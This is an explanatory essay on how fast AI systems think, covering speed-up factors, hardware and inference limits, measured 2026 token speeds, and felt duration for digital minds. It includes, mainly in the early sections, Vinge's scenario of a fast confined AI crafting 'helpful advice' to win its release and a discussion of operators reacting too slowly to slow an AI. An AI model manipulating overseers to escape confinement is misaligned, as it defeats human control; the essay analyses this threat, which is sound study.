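# Whether a powerful AI could be slowed down or starved of compute, and what thinking faster than humans would give it

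## What does it mean to say that an AI thinks faster than a person?

An AI thinks faster than a person if it does the same mental work in less time. The usual measure is the speed-up factor, the number of days of human thought that a system completes in one day. At a factor of one million, a system does a year of human thought in about 31.5 seconds, since a year contains about 31.5 million seconds.

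The idea of an AI thinking a million times faster than a person comes from thought experiments and does not describe any machine in use. But it has influenced a lot of writing about AI risk, because a mind that fast could plan and act before anyone noticed a problem.

### The vocabulary of speed

An AI runs on compute, which means both the processing hardware and the arithmetic it performs. Engineers count that arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly single additions or multiplications, and measure its rate in operations per second (FLOP/s). Developers use compute to train a system, which means adjusting it until it performs well, and then to run the finished system to produce output. Running the system is called inference, and an AI's thinking speed is how fast it does inference.

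Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model normally writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Serial speed is how fast a single chain of such dependent steps runs. Throughput is the total work per second of all the chains running at once. Latency is the delay before one step, message or answer is finished.

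Throughput can increase without shortening the wait for an answer. Suppose a data centre holds 1,000 conversations at once and writes 50 tokens per second in each. Its throughput is 50,000 tokens, or about 37,500 words, per second. A user who wants a 1,000-token answer waits 20 seconds. If the owner doubles the number of machines and the number of conversations, throughput doubles, but the user still waits 20 seconds.

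The same difference exists between many copies of an AI and one fast copy. Ten copies that each think at human speed and one copy that thinks ten times faster have equal throughput, because both complete ten days of human work per day. If they have to assess a hundred unrelated documents, each of which takes a person a day, both finish in ten days. But suppose they have to work through a proof with a hundred steps, each of which takes a person a day and cannot begin until the previous one is done. The fast copy still needs ten days, while the ten copies need a hundred because only one of them can do useful work at a time.

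Most real tasks fall in between. *Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would be only slightly faster than one.

Subjective time is time measured by how much thinking a mind gets done, with a human's rate as the unit. A system with a speed-up factor of 1,000 has 1,000 hours of subjective time in every hour on the clock. The term does not imply that the system feels anything. Felt duration is how long an experience, if there is one, seems to last to whoever has it. A mind could in principle do a year's work without feeling that a year had passed.

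| Speed-up factor | Clock time for one year of thought | Subjective time in one clock hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 42 days |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 1.1 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 114 years |

A single speed-up factor makes full sense only if the machine and the person do the same thinking. Software that writes a page in seconds but fails at something a child can do has a different speed-up factor for each task it can manage. This is partly why the early literature relied so heavily on whole brain emulation, a hypothetical detailed computer simulation of one particular human brain, which would make the comparison exact.

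### Where the idea comes from

Ray Solomonoff's argument that machine progress could become very rapid is, in present terms, about throughput, and does not depend on speeding up any individual mind. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain then cost about ten million dollars and that the price of computing halved every four years or so. He thought that once a machine could solve problems about as well as a person, it should take little more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the whole community of computer scientists. These artificial researchers would then shorten the halving time itself, so that computing improved ever faster. He pictured a scientific community a hundred times the size of the existing one producing relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and the rest of a century's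 inventions in a single year.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described a single accelerated mind in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*. In his scenario, a robot surgeon replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, layer by layer, until the mind runs entirely on the machine. The computer has a control labelled "speed". It is set to "slow" during the operation, to keep the simulation in step with the living tissue, but afterwards the patient can turn it up and think a thousand times faster. The patient then has time to research whether to catch a falling object while it is still falling, and a month of events takes up about a century of subjective time (more precisely, 83 years). Moravec expected boredom to be a serious difficulty, and thought that delaying it would be one of the first changes anyone made to such a mind.

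Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued that speed alone could let a machine escape confinement. Some of his contemporaries hoped to confine a superhuman machine and use only the results it handed out. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release. At that ratio, three years for the prisoner would be about a minute and a half for the masters. Vinge called a mind that is merely human but fast "weakly superhuman". He expected it to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time" and did not think it the most important case. He thought strong superhumanity would differ in kind, and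 he doubted that a dog's mind would reach human insight however fast it ran.

The current term, "speed superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki paraphrases it as a mind that has all the abilities of an ordinary human mind but exercises them much faster. Such a mind doesn't need deeper insight than a human has. Bostrom used "quality superintelligence" for a mind with that deeper insight, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, and "collective superintelligence" for a large number of smaller minds that work together.

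His simplest example of a speed superintelligence, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), was a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. At 10,000 times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Eight hours at that speed equal a little over 900 years, so the thousand-year figure is about right.

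Bostrom's best-known illustration slightly exaggerates the effect. He describes a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. A cup dropped from a height of one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like about 75 minutes to that mind.

### The argument from hardware

None of these stories explains why a computer could run a mind so quickly. The standard explanation compares the components of computers and brains. Bostrom gives his version in an extract from his book, which AI Impacts, a research group, reprints as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

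The comparison begins with how fast neurons and microprocessors operate. A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second (200 Hz), while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles per second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast.

Computers can also send signals between their parts faster than brains can. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, whereas computer components can communicate by light, which travels at about 300 million metres per second, 2.5 million times faster. Faster signals allow a larger system. If any two parts must be able to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart using nerve fibres, not far beyond the dimensions of a head, but up to 1,500 kilometres apart using light. Bostrom therefore compares the largest such electronic system to a dwarf planet in size.

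A train of thought is a series of steps. In each step, some components act and pass on the result. If a computer performs every action ten million times faster than a brain does, and every transfer 2.5 million times faster, it completes the whole series at least 2.5 million times faster. A mind running on a computer could therefore think millions of times faster than a person.

Bostrom drew a more careful conclusion from the numbers in this passage. Because neurons are slow, he wrote, the brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, and nothing it does in under a second can use much more than about a hundred sequential steps. He inferred that many mental tasks would go far better if fast sequential processing supplemented the brain's parallel processing. Others inferred the speed of thought directly from the speed of chips. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) observed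 that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells, and concluded that people could design minds that think a million times faster than they do (quoted in *Such A Future Cannot Be Realized Through Biology*). To such a being, he added, half a minute might seem as long as a year.

That "Hence" needs a premise which the comparison does not supply, namely that one clock cycle does the work of one neural step. A clock cycle is the time in which a processor carries out something very simple, such as part of an addition. When a neuron fires, it has first combined signals arriving from many other cells. If a computer needs *k* cycles, one after another, to do what a neuron does in one step, the speed-up factor from component speed becomes

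10,000,000 / *k*.

The computer runs ten million times as fast as the brain if *k* is 1, but only keeps pace with it if *k* is ten million.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, explain their assumptions about its speed on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* supposes that a transistor circuit must change state 1,000 times in series to reproduce one neural spike, and concludes that a mind could still run 10,000 times faster than a human one. They consider this allowance generous, but it covers only the passage of the spike, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They give no measurement for that computation, but say they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in series. They also assume purpose-built circuits with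 as many transistors as needed, so their figure is a claim about what physics permits, not a forecast for any existing computer.

A machine with fast parts can still think slowly if it has too little hardware for the mind it is running. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) compared human vision with the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research. It estimated that the visual system applies 10,000 simple operations per second, each to an image of a million points. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of 1.6 million. (Moravec reduced this to about 100,000 because some of the operations may not be necessary.) The PDP-10's circuits switched far faster than any neuron, but it processed the points of an image one by one, while the eye and brain processed them all together. The researcher Ege Erdil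 has also objected to clock-speed comparisons for modern AI. The ratio of ten million is no substitute for measuring the speed of real systems.

### Speed that depends on hardware

Moravec's control knob could also slow a mind down. Vinge mentioned in passing, as a far-fetched possibility, that someone might build the equivalent of a human mind on hardware weaker than a brain if they accepted a being that was "literally slow". Its speed-up factor would be below one. At 0.01, it would need a hundred days to do one day of human thinking. Software that is a formidable planner on one machine could therefore be harmless on a much slower one.

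The first question is whether thinking a thousand or a million times faster would let an AI outmanoeuvre people, or whether it would spend most of its subjective time waiting for deliveries, experiments and replies. The second is whether people could use the AI's need for hardware to take that speed away, by slowing the system down, keeping it off other computers, or limiting the supply of chips. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because speed might be decisive but easy to remove, or a modest advantage that nobody could reverse.

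The time people need to react matters both to whether an AI could be slowed down and to what it would gain from thinking faster. Sandberg (2018) lists among the dangers of faster computation a growing gap in speed between a system and the people who control it. An operator may be able to slow an AI from 1,000 times human speed to human speed, but if the operator takes an hour to decide, the AI will have had the equivalent of about six weeks to think.

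## How fast do AI systems think today, and what limits their speed?

The most capable language models usually write 50 to 60 tokens per second, though specialised hardware has run one of them at up to 750. At that speed, the model writes about 560 words per second, which is far faster than anyone talks but still far short of the thought experiments in which a mind runs a million times faster than a human's. The rate depends on how many sequential steps a model must complete for each token and how long each step takes.

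### How a language model produces a token

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a stack of layers. To produce one token, the computer converts the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through each layer in order. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The computer picks a token with a high score, adds it to the text, and starts again at the first layer.

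Each layer has an attention stage, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward stage, which transforms the result. Both consist mainly of matrix multiplications, in which the computer multiplies lists of numbers by a large grid of weights. In *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil counted four multiplications per layer that normally have to happen one after another, so a model with 80 layers normally needs 320 consecutive multiplications for every token.

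Fetching the weights from separate memory chips beside the processor takes much longer than doing the arithmetic. For example, Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that many companies use for AI, reads about 3.3 terabytes per second from its memory. If a single H100 could hold the whole model, it would need 42 milliseconds to read the weights, and it would have to do so for every token. The arithmetic for each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which the same chip can do in about 0.14 milliseconds.

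Operators fill the idle time by handling many requests together. The chip can apply each weight to about 300 conversations in the time it takes to fetch the next one. This raises throughput about 300-fold, but each user still waits 42 milliseconds per token.

Operators shorten that wait by splitting the weights across several chips, which read their shares at the same time. Each chip then holds only part of every result, so after each multiplication the chips must exchange their parts and add them up before any of them can start the next multiplication.

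### Erdil's objection to clock speeds

In an earlier post, *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil used this kind of reasoning against comparing neurons with microprocessors. A GPU's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but the chip does nothing useful in that time. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, reading from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds for even the smallest matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to keep the hardware busy.

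He then counted the steps. A typical large model might have about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in sequence in each. (He assumed a design that runs the attention and feedforward stages side by side, which halves the usual four.) The time per token is then

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds,

which allows 50 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they could do far more in parallel.

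His numbers also suggest a value for *k*, the number of clock cycles needed to do the work of one neural step, if one matrix multiplication corresponds to one round of firing in the brain. At 200 firings per second, a round lasts 5 milliseconds, 50 times as long as the multiplication. On this loose analogy, *k* is about 200,000 for a two-gigahertz chip, which reduces a ten-million-fold speed advantage to 50-fold.

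Later hardware has exceeded Erdil's figure of 50 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, a system spends 1.3 milliseconds on each token. If each token still requires 200 sequential steps, each step lasts less than 7 microseconds. His method still applies, because engineers can speed up a model only by cutting the number of sequential steps per token or the time per step.

### Why operators cannot buy unlimited speed

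Epoch AI's summary of *Inference Economics of Language Models* divides the time for one pass through the layers into four components:

- Arithmetic time is the time the processor cores spend on additions and multiplications.
- Memory time is the time it takes to move weights and other data from memory to the cores.
- Network transfer time is the size of the messages between chips divided by the capacity of the links.
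- Latency is the fixed delay in starting an operation or an exchange, whatever its size. With one common protocol on an eight-chip H100 machine, combining results takes at least 30 microseconds even if the result is a single byte.

Some of these overlap, since a chip can calculate while it reads. Erdil's model accounts for this overlap and searches for the fastest arrangement at each price.

As rules of thumb, a model's speed falls with the square root of its size and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips read their memory. A model four times larger runs at half the speed, and one a hundred times larger runs at a tenth. Increasing bandwidth eightfold doubles the speed. Quadrupling a model's size without slowing it down therefore requires eight times the bandwidth.

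The simplest version of the model shows where the rules come from. It ignores the size of the messages and gives the delay per token as

delay = 2*Lmh*(√*n* − 1) + *W*/(*nB*).

Here *L* is the number of layers, *m* the number of sequential multiplications in each layer, *h* the time for a message to pass between neighbouring chips, *n* the number of chips, *W* the size of the weights in bytes and *B* the memory bandwidth of one chip. The first term is the time spent on messages. It grows as the operator adds chips, because each exchange involves about √*n* chips and the messages pass from one to the next. The second term is the time spent reading weights, which shrinks with more chips.

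For Llama 3 70B on H100s, with 80 layers, four multiplications per layer and one microsecond per message, the formula gives these results:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging messages | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms | 162 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down. Erdil's maximum speed for an eight-billion-parameter model is 966 tokens per second, on 11 chips. For PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, it is 86 tokens per second, on 79 chips. He expected real services to be slower, partly because providers also care about cost.

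If the operator always uses the best number of chips, the shortest possible delay for a large model is approximately

3(*Lmh*)^(2/3) × (*W*/*B*)^(1/3).

Speed in the formula depends on the cube root of bandwidth, which gives the second rule. It also depends on the cube root of the size of the weights, and larger models tend to have more layers, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of their parameter count. Together these two effects produce the square root in the first rule. In the formula, the number of layers and the message delay matter more than bandwidth. A large model could run about twice as fast if messages took 0.35 microseconds instead of one.

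Both rules are approximate, but the square-root rule fits the measurements Erdil cites. Google's best times per token for versions of PaLM with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Given the time for the smallest version, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. The rule applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token and so have less to read.

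Because of the fixed delays, spending more per token eventually stops making a model faster. Without them, Epoch AI points out, an operator could keep quadrupling the model's speed for each doubling of the cost per token. Speculative decoding gets more from each pass by having a small model guess the next few tokens and the large one check all the guesses at once. Epoch AI found that this can double a large model's speed at no extra cost and with no loss of quality.

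### Speeds in 2026

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, at 54 tokens per second. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a Fast mode at twice the normal price. Vercel, a cloud company that passes customers' requests on to AI providers, reports that mode's median speed on live traffic as 84 tokens per second on its page *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*.

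Other leading models run at similar speeds on ordinary hardware. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives a speed of 62 tokens per second for Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses an estimated 50 billion of them for each token. The chipmaker Cerebras puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at around 60 tokens per second. These speeds are close to the 50 that Erdil calculated for older chips. Developers may have used much of the improvement in hardware to run larger models, although most do not disclose their models' sizes.

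Specialised chips are much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, at up to 750 tokens per second, or up to 14 times the standard speed. Both figures are OpenAI's own, and the company offered the service to a small group of customers. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, compared the 750 tokens per second with speeds from Artificial Analysis and calculated that the service was 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

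Ultrafast runs on processors from Cerebras, each of which is an entire silicon wafer. Cerebras (2026) explains that the wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory beside its 900,000 cores, so the weights move only a short distance. The memory delivers 21 petabytes per second, about 6,400 times the bandwidth of an H100. GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for one wafer, so Cerebras spreads its layers over several and sends only intermediate results between them. Cerebras says the weights and numerical precision are the same as in the standard service, so the extra speed does not come from a smaller model. In the company's tests, complete tasks ran six or seven times faster, which is less than the headline figure.

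In May 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a trillion-parameter model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest cloud provider, which used GPUs, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). GPU systems are also improving. In November, EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reported 848 tokens per second for a single session of that model on a rack of Nvidia GPUs. A reading on the same rack about a month earlier was 596.

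The highest speeds come from small models. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes Groq 3 LPX, an Nvidia system whose 256 chips also keep the weights in memory on the processor. Artificial Analysis measured it at 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters. The fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours Nvidia because its private test system handled one request at a time, while the public services handled many customers at once. On stage, Nvidia showed a speed of 10,996 tokens per second, which it described as self-reported. It did not show results for a trillion-parameter model. Each chip has only about half a gigabyte of memory, so a model of that size would need a thousand chips or more.

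The Canadian company Taalas built a model's weights permanently into the circuits of a chip. Financial Express (2026) reports the company's claim of over 17,000 tokens per second for each user on Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from 2024. *Hardwired*, published about three weeks after the launch, notes that no independent tests had appeared. It gives about 1,900 tokens per second for the same model on Cerebras hardware. Taalas stored the weights at only three or six bits each, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, and such compression can lower the quality of a model's answers. The chip can run no other model. AMD (2026) announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, the company's next chip is for models of about 20 billion parameters.

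| Model and hardware | Date | Parameters | Tokens per second | Time per token | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Sept 2026 | undisclosed | 54 | 19 ms | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | Sept 2026 | undisclosed | 84 | 12 ms | Vercel |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Aug 2026 | undisclosed | up to 750 | 1.3 ms | OpenAI, the seller |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | May 2026 | 1 trillion | 981 | 1.0 ms | Artificial Analysis, via VentureBeat |
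| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | Aug 2026 | 31 billion | 3,431 | 0.3 ms | Artificial Analysis, via Tom's Hardware |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas HC1 | Feb 2026 | 8 billion | about 17,000 | 0.06 ms | Taalas, via Financial Express |

A few models avoid writing one token at a time. Diffusion language models start with a passage of blanks and fill in many on each pass, so they need fewer passes than there are tokens. One of them, Mercury 2, was the fastest model in the July 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, at 939 tokens per second. None of the four most capable models in that ranking was among the four fastest.

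### How many times faster than a person?

People speak at about 150 words per minute in ordinary conversation, or 2.5 words per second. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode produces 750 tokens per second, or about 560 words, which is about 225 times as fast. GPT-6 Astra produces 54 tokens per second at its standard speed, which is about 16 times as fast as speech.

Silent thought is harder to time, but silent reading is a rough substitute because it involves following words without pronouncing them. Epoch AI recalls that developers once considered a model fast enough if it matched "human reading speed", which they took to be 10 tokens per second. On that baseline, Ultrafast is 75 times as fast as a person and standard Astra is about five times as fast. Ten tokens per second is 450 words per minute, which is fast for a reader, so this baseline makes the models' advantage smaller than a typical reader's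 speed would. People also think without putting every step into words, and counting this would reduce the advantage further.

None of these numbers is a true speed-up factor, because tokens are a poor measure of thought. Much of what a model writes is reasoning that comes before the answer, so a model that writes faster can still finish later if it needs more reasoning. In the test of Kimi K2.6, writing the 500-token answer at 981 tokens per second would take about half a second. Cerebras reports that the full response took 5.6 seconds, because the system first had to process a 10,000-token request and reason about it. On Moonshot's own service, the response took 163.7 seconds.

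Models also differ in how much they get done with each token. OpenAI says that Astra achieved better results than earlier models in several evaluations while writing substantially fewer tokens. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's announcement of Astra. If OpenAI's figures for Ultrafast are a guide to Sol's normal speed, both models write at about 54 tokens per second in standard mode, so Astra didn't finish sooner by writing noticeably faster.

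A more informative measure is how long a complete task takes when a person and a machine do it equally well. Chess is an early example, because both players' thinking time is measured. Erdil recalled in the discussion of his post on clock speeds that in 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue played about as well as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on home computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the best human players to match them.

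At other tasks, computers are far faster than people. Erdil estimated that they multiply 32-bit integers at least ten billion times faster, but that language models at the time wrote only about 20 times faster than a quick typist. Taalas's chip wrote a month-by-month history of the Second World War in 0.138 seconds. At its advertised speed, it would produce about 1,750 words in that time. Someone typing one word per second without pausing to think would need 29 minutes, which would make the chip almost 13,000 times faster, though only for a small model on a task that needs little reasoning.

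*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends measuring response speed across every kind of mental task. It treats speed as only partly a mental ability, because how quickly a system solves a problem depends on its hardware and network connection as well as its thinking strategies.

### How fast could hardware run a mind?

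Present speeds are well below what physics permits. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern took a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter model on Cerebras hardware wrote a program in 1.5 seconds, and listed ten ways to reduce that time. Developers could have the model write less, by designing a programming language that needs few tokens or training the model to reason internally instead of spelling out each step. They could also shrink the model by removing weights, storing them less precisely or merging layers. A system could try several short lines of reasoning in parallel and keep the best, or prepare for a user's likely replies before they arrive.

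The remaining suggestions concern hardware. Engineers could run chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, build chips for a single model, or use light instead of electrical signals. They could also retrain a model into logic gates with no separate layers, which would remove many of the sequential steps in Erdil's calculation. Another suggestion was to hard-wire the weights, which Taalas has since done for a small model. Gwern would not be surprised if all the improvements together cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold gain. That figure is a guess, and much of the gain would come from doing less work for the same program. A whole brain emulation could not take those shortcuts, because it has to reproduce what the brain does.

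A commenter on Erdil's post who works on AI hardware argued that engineers could already build something about a million times faster than a brain. Present chips reuse multipliers for different weights. If each of the 175 billion weights in a model the size of GPT-3 had its own multiplier, the chip would not have to fetch any weights. It could then start a new calculation on every clock cycle, more than a billion times per second. The commenter put the brain's rate at about a thousand per second. By this estimate, the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100.

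Erdil replied that so much circuitry would be too large to run at that speed. He calculated that a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, roughly one for each connection in a human brain, would cover about two square kilometres. Light takes more than three microseconds to travel one kilometre, which limits a shared clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. That is 300 times the brain's rate, or less if signals have to cross the machine more than once per tick. The commenter answered that designers would divide the circuits among thousands of chips, each with its own clock, and link them with light. Each chip could then run at full speed, but Erdil pointed out that messages between chips would still delay every token.

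The economist Robin Hanson was more optimistic about brain emulations in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected the cost of running one to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed, and more steeply after that. An emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would then cost about a thousand times as much per hour of clock time as one running at human speed, but about the same per hour of subjective time. Today's language models on GPUs do not scale as well. In the Llama 3 70B example, adding chips beyond 26 does not help.

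Heat is another obstacle. Erdil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, on 20 watts. An H100 performs about as many operations but draws 700 watts. At that efficiency, doing the brain's work a thousand times faster would take 700 kilowatts, and doing it a million times faster would take 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Heat already limits much smaller systems. Nvidia says that spreading heat more evenly across each chip improves Groq 3 LPX's performance by 10 to 11%.

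A fast machine must also be compact, which makes it harder to cool. Bostrom's limit of 1,500 kilometres allowed a hundredth of a second for a message and a reply. A mind that runs a million times faster has only ten billionths of a second for the same exchange, so its parts can be no more than 1.5 metres apart. Nobody knows how to remove 700 megawatts of heat from a space that small. John Carmack, a programmer whom Gwern quotes, imagined a tightly packed supercomputer that gives off a gigawatt in a swimming pool of circulating coolant, but a swimming pool is much wider than 1.5 metres. A single mind therefore could not be the size of a dwarf planet and also run a million times faster.

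Distance also slows a fast mind's contact with the rest of the world. Light takes 6.7 milliseconds to reach a computer 1,000 kilometres away and return. For a mind with a speed-up factor of 1,000, that is almost seven seconds of subjective time. At a factor of one million, it is almost two hours, not counting the time the other computer takes to reply. Signals in ordinary optical cables take about 50% longer, because light travels more slowly in glass.

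### Do buyers want the fastest model?

The researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that developers will push AI speeds towards these limits. Larger models usually give better answers but run more slowly, and he noted that many people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it was slower. He guessed that, for the most complex and economically important decisions, buyers will keep choosing quality over speed until AI speeds settle within a factor of 10 or 100 of a person's. For some decisions, they might even accept an AI that takes longer than a human would.

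The reply was that this could not last once AI had greatly accelerated the economy. If the economy doubled every few weeks, designing and building physical structures fast enough would require thinking far faster than humans do. This argument concerns a later stage of development and assumes that such growth happens. Barnett was unsure what physical limits would allow by then.

Since their exchange, companies have started to sell speed separately. Willison reported that in February 2026 Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) describes speed as a new area of competition between developers. It attributes the change to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and have to wait for the model at each one.

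Such prices show that some customers value speed highly, but they do not refute Barnett, because these customers get the same model with no loss of quality. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and less capable coding model that runs at more than 1,000 tokens per second, is a closer test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) recommended it for quick edits while a programmer watches, and described the company's larger models as particularly strong on tasks that take hours or days. That division of work fits Barnett's expectation. His range extends to about 100 times human speed. GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode is within that range when compared with human reading, but already exceeds it when compared with human speech.

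## Does a faster mind experience more time?

By definition, a faster mind has more subjective time per clock hour. Whether it also feels more time pass is a separate question, which arises only for minds that have experiences.

Arguments about the power of AI depend only on subjective time. A system that does a thousand days of planning in one day has the same advantage whether or not the planning feels like anything. Arguments about the welfare of digital minds also depend on felt duration. If an emulated brain is in pain, its speed might determine whether one clock hour of that pain is as bad as one hour of human pain or a thousand hours.

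One example can test the main positions. Suppose that a whole brain emulation is conscious and goes through an hour of pain in a simulated room. A fast computer could run that hour in one second, 3,600 times faster than a brain would. A slower computer could take an hour, or a year if it ran each step at the same speed but halted for long periods between steps. The computation is the same each time, and the room keeps pace with the emulation, so the emulation can't tell from anything inside the simulation how fast it is running.

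### The argument from identical computations

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) consider a digital mind that lives through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. They conclude that subjective years seem to be the right measure of how much well-being such a mind gains from a longer life. It could get more subjective years by paying for more hardware. This is one of several reasons they give for thinking that digital minds could get far more well-being than people from the same resources.

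*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that running the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience. An emulation that runs twice as fast would therefore have twice as much experience per hour of clock time. This argument assumes that the computation alone determines the experience and that changing the speed doesn't change the computation.

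In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from her birth to her death. Computers then simulate her whole life from the recording, some in less than an hour and others over decades. Every copy has the same experiences in the same order, and none can tell how fast it is running. Many people conclude that all these lives contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain, and therefore that these amounts cannot depend on clock time. Mogensen rejects that conclusion.

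Mogensen replies that the lives match only if one compares the right moments. An hour after the start, a fast copy has died of old age while Simone is a newborn. Their experiences do match at the same point in each life story, but comparing them that way already assumes that subjective time is what counts.

Accepting any pairing of moments that makes the experiences match does not help either. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain, in one case for one second and in another for two. Each time *t* in the shorter pain can be paired with time 2*t* in the longer one, and the mind could not notice any difference between the paired moments. By this standard the two pains would be equally bad, but the longer one is surely worse.

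Bostrom and Shulman can agree that two seconds of pain are worse than one. At the same speed, two seconds take twice as much computation, so under their principle the longer pain is also twice as large. The example refutes one way of defining "feels the same", but not their principle.

Mogensen's other reply is to the first premise. The standard mathematical model of a computer, the Turing machine, describes a sequence of states without specifying how long each one lasts. If a mind were only such a sequence, its speed could make no difference to it. Mogensen answers that conscious experience unfolds in time, so a model that leaves time out is presumably incomplete. This is a reason to doubt the premise, but it doesn't show that a slower run contains more pain.

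### Counting copies

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. In an earlier paper, *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom asked whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He argued for two, a position he called Duplication, and against the alternative, Unification.

Bostrom also objects to Unification on ethical grounds. It implies that copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and that torture would be less wrong if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thought likely, every possible brain state probably does exist elsewhere, so Unification would imply that nobody could cause any pain.

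Another argument against Unification is that it would undermine our trust in measurements. In an infinite universe, some observers will measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin even if it is really 2.7, because their instruments fail. People can still trust the usual reading because far more observers get the correct result. Under Unification, this explanation fails because identical experiences count only once, however many observers have them.

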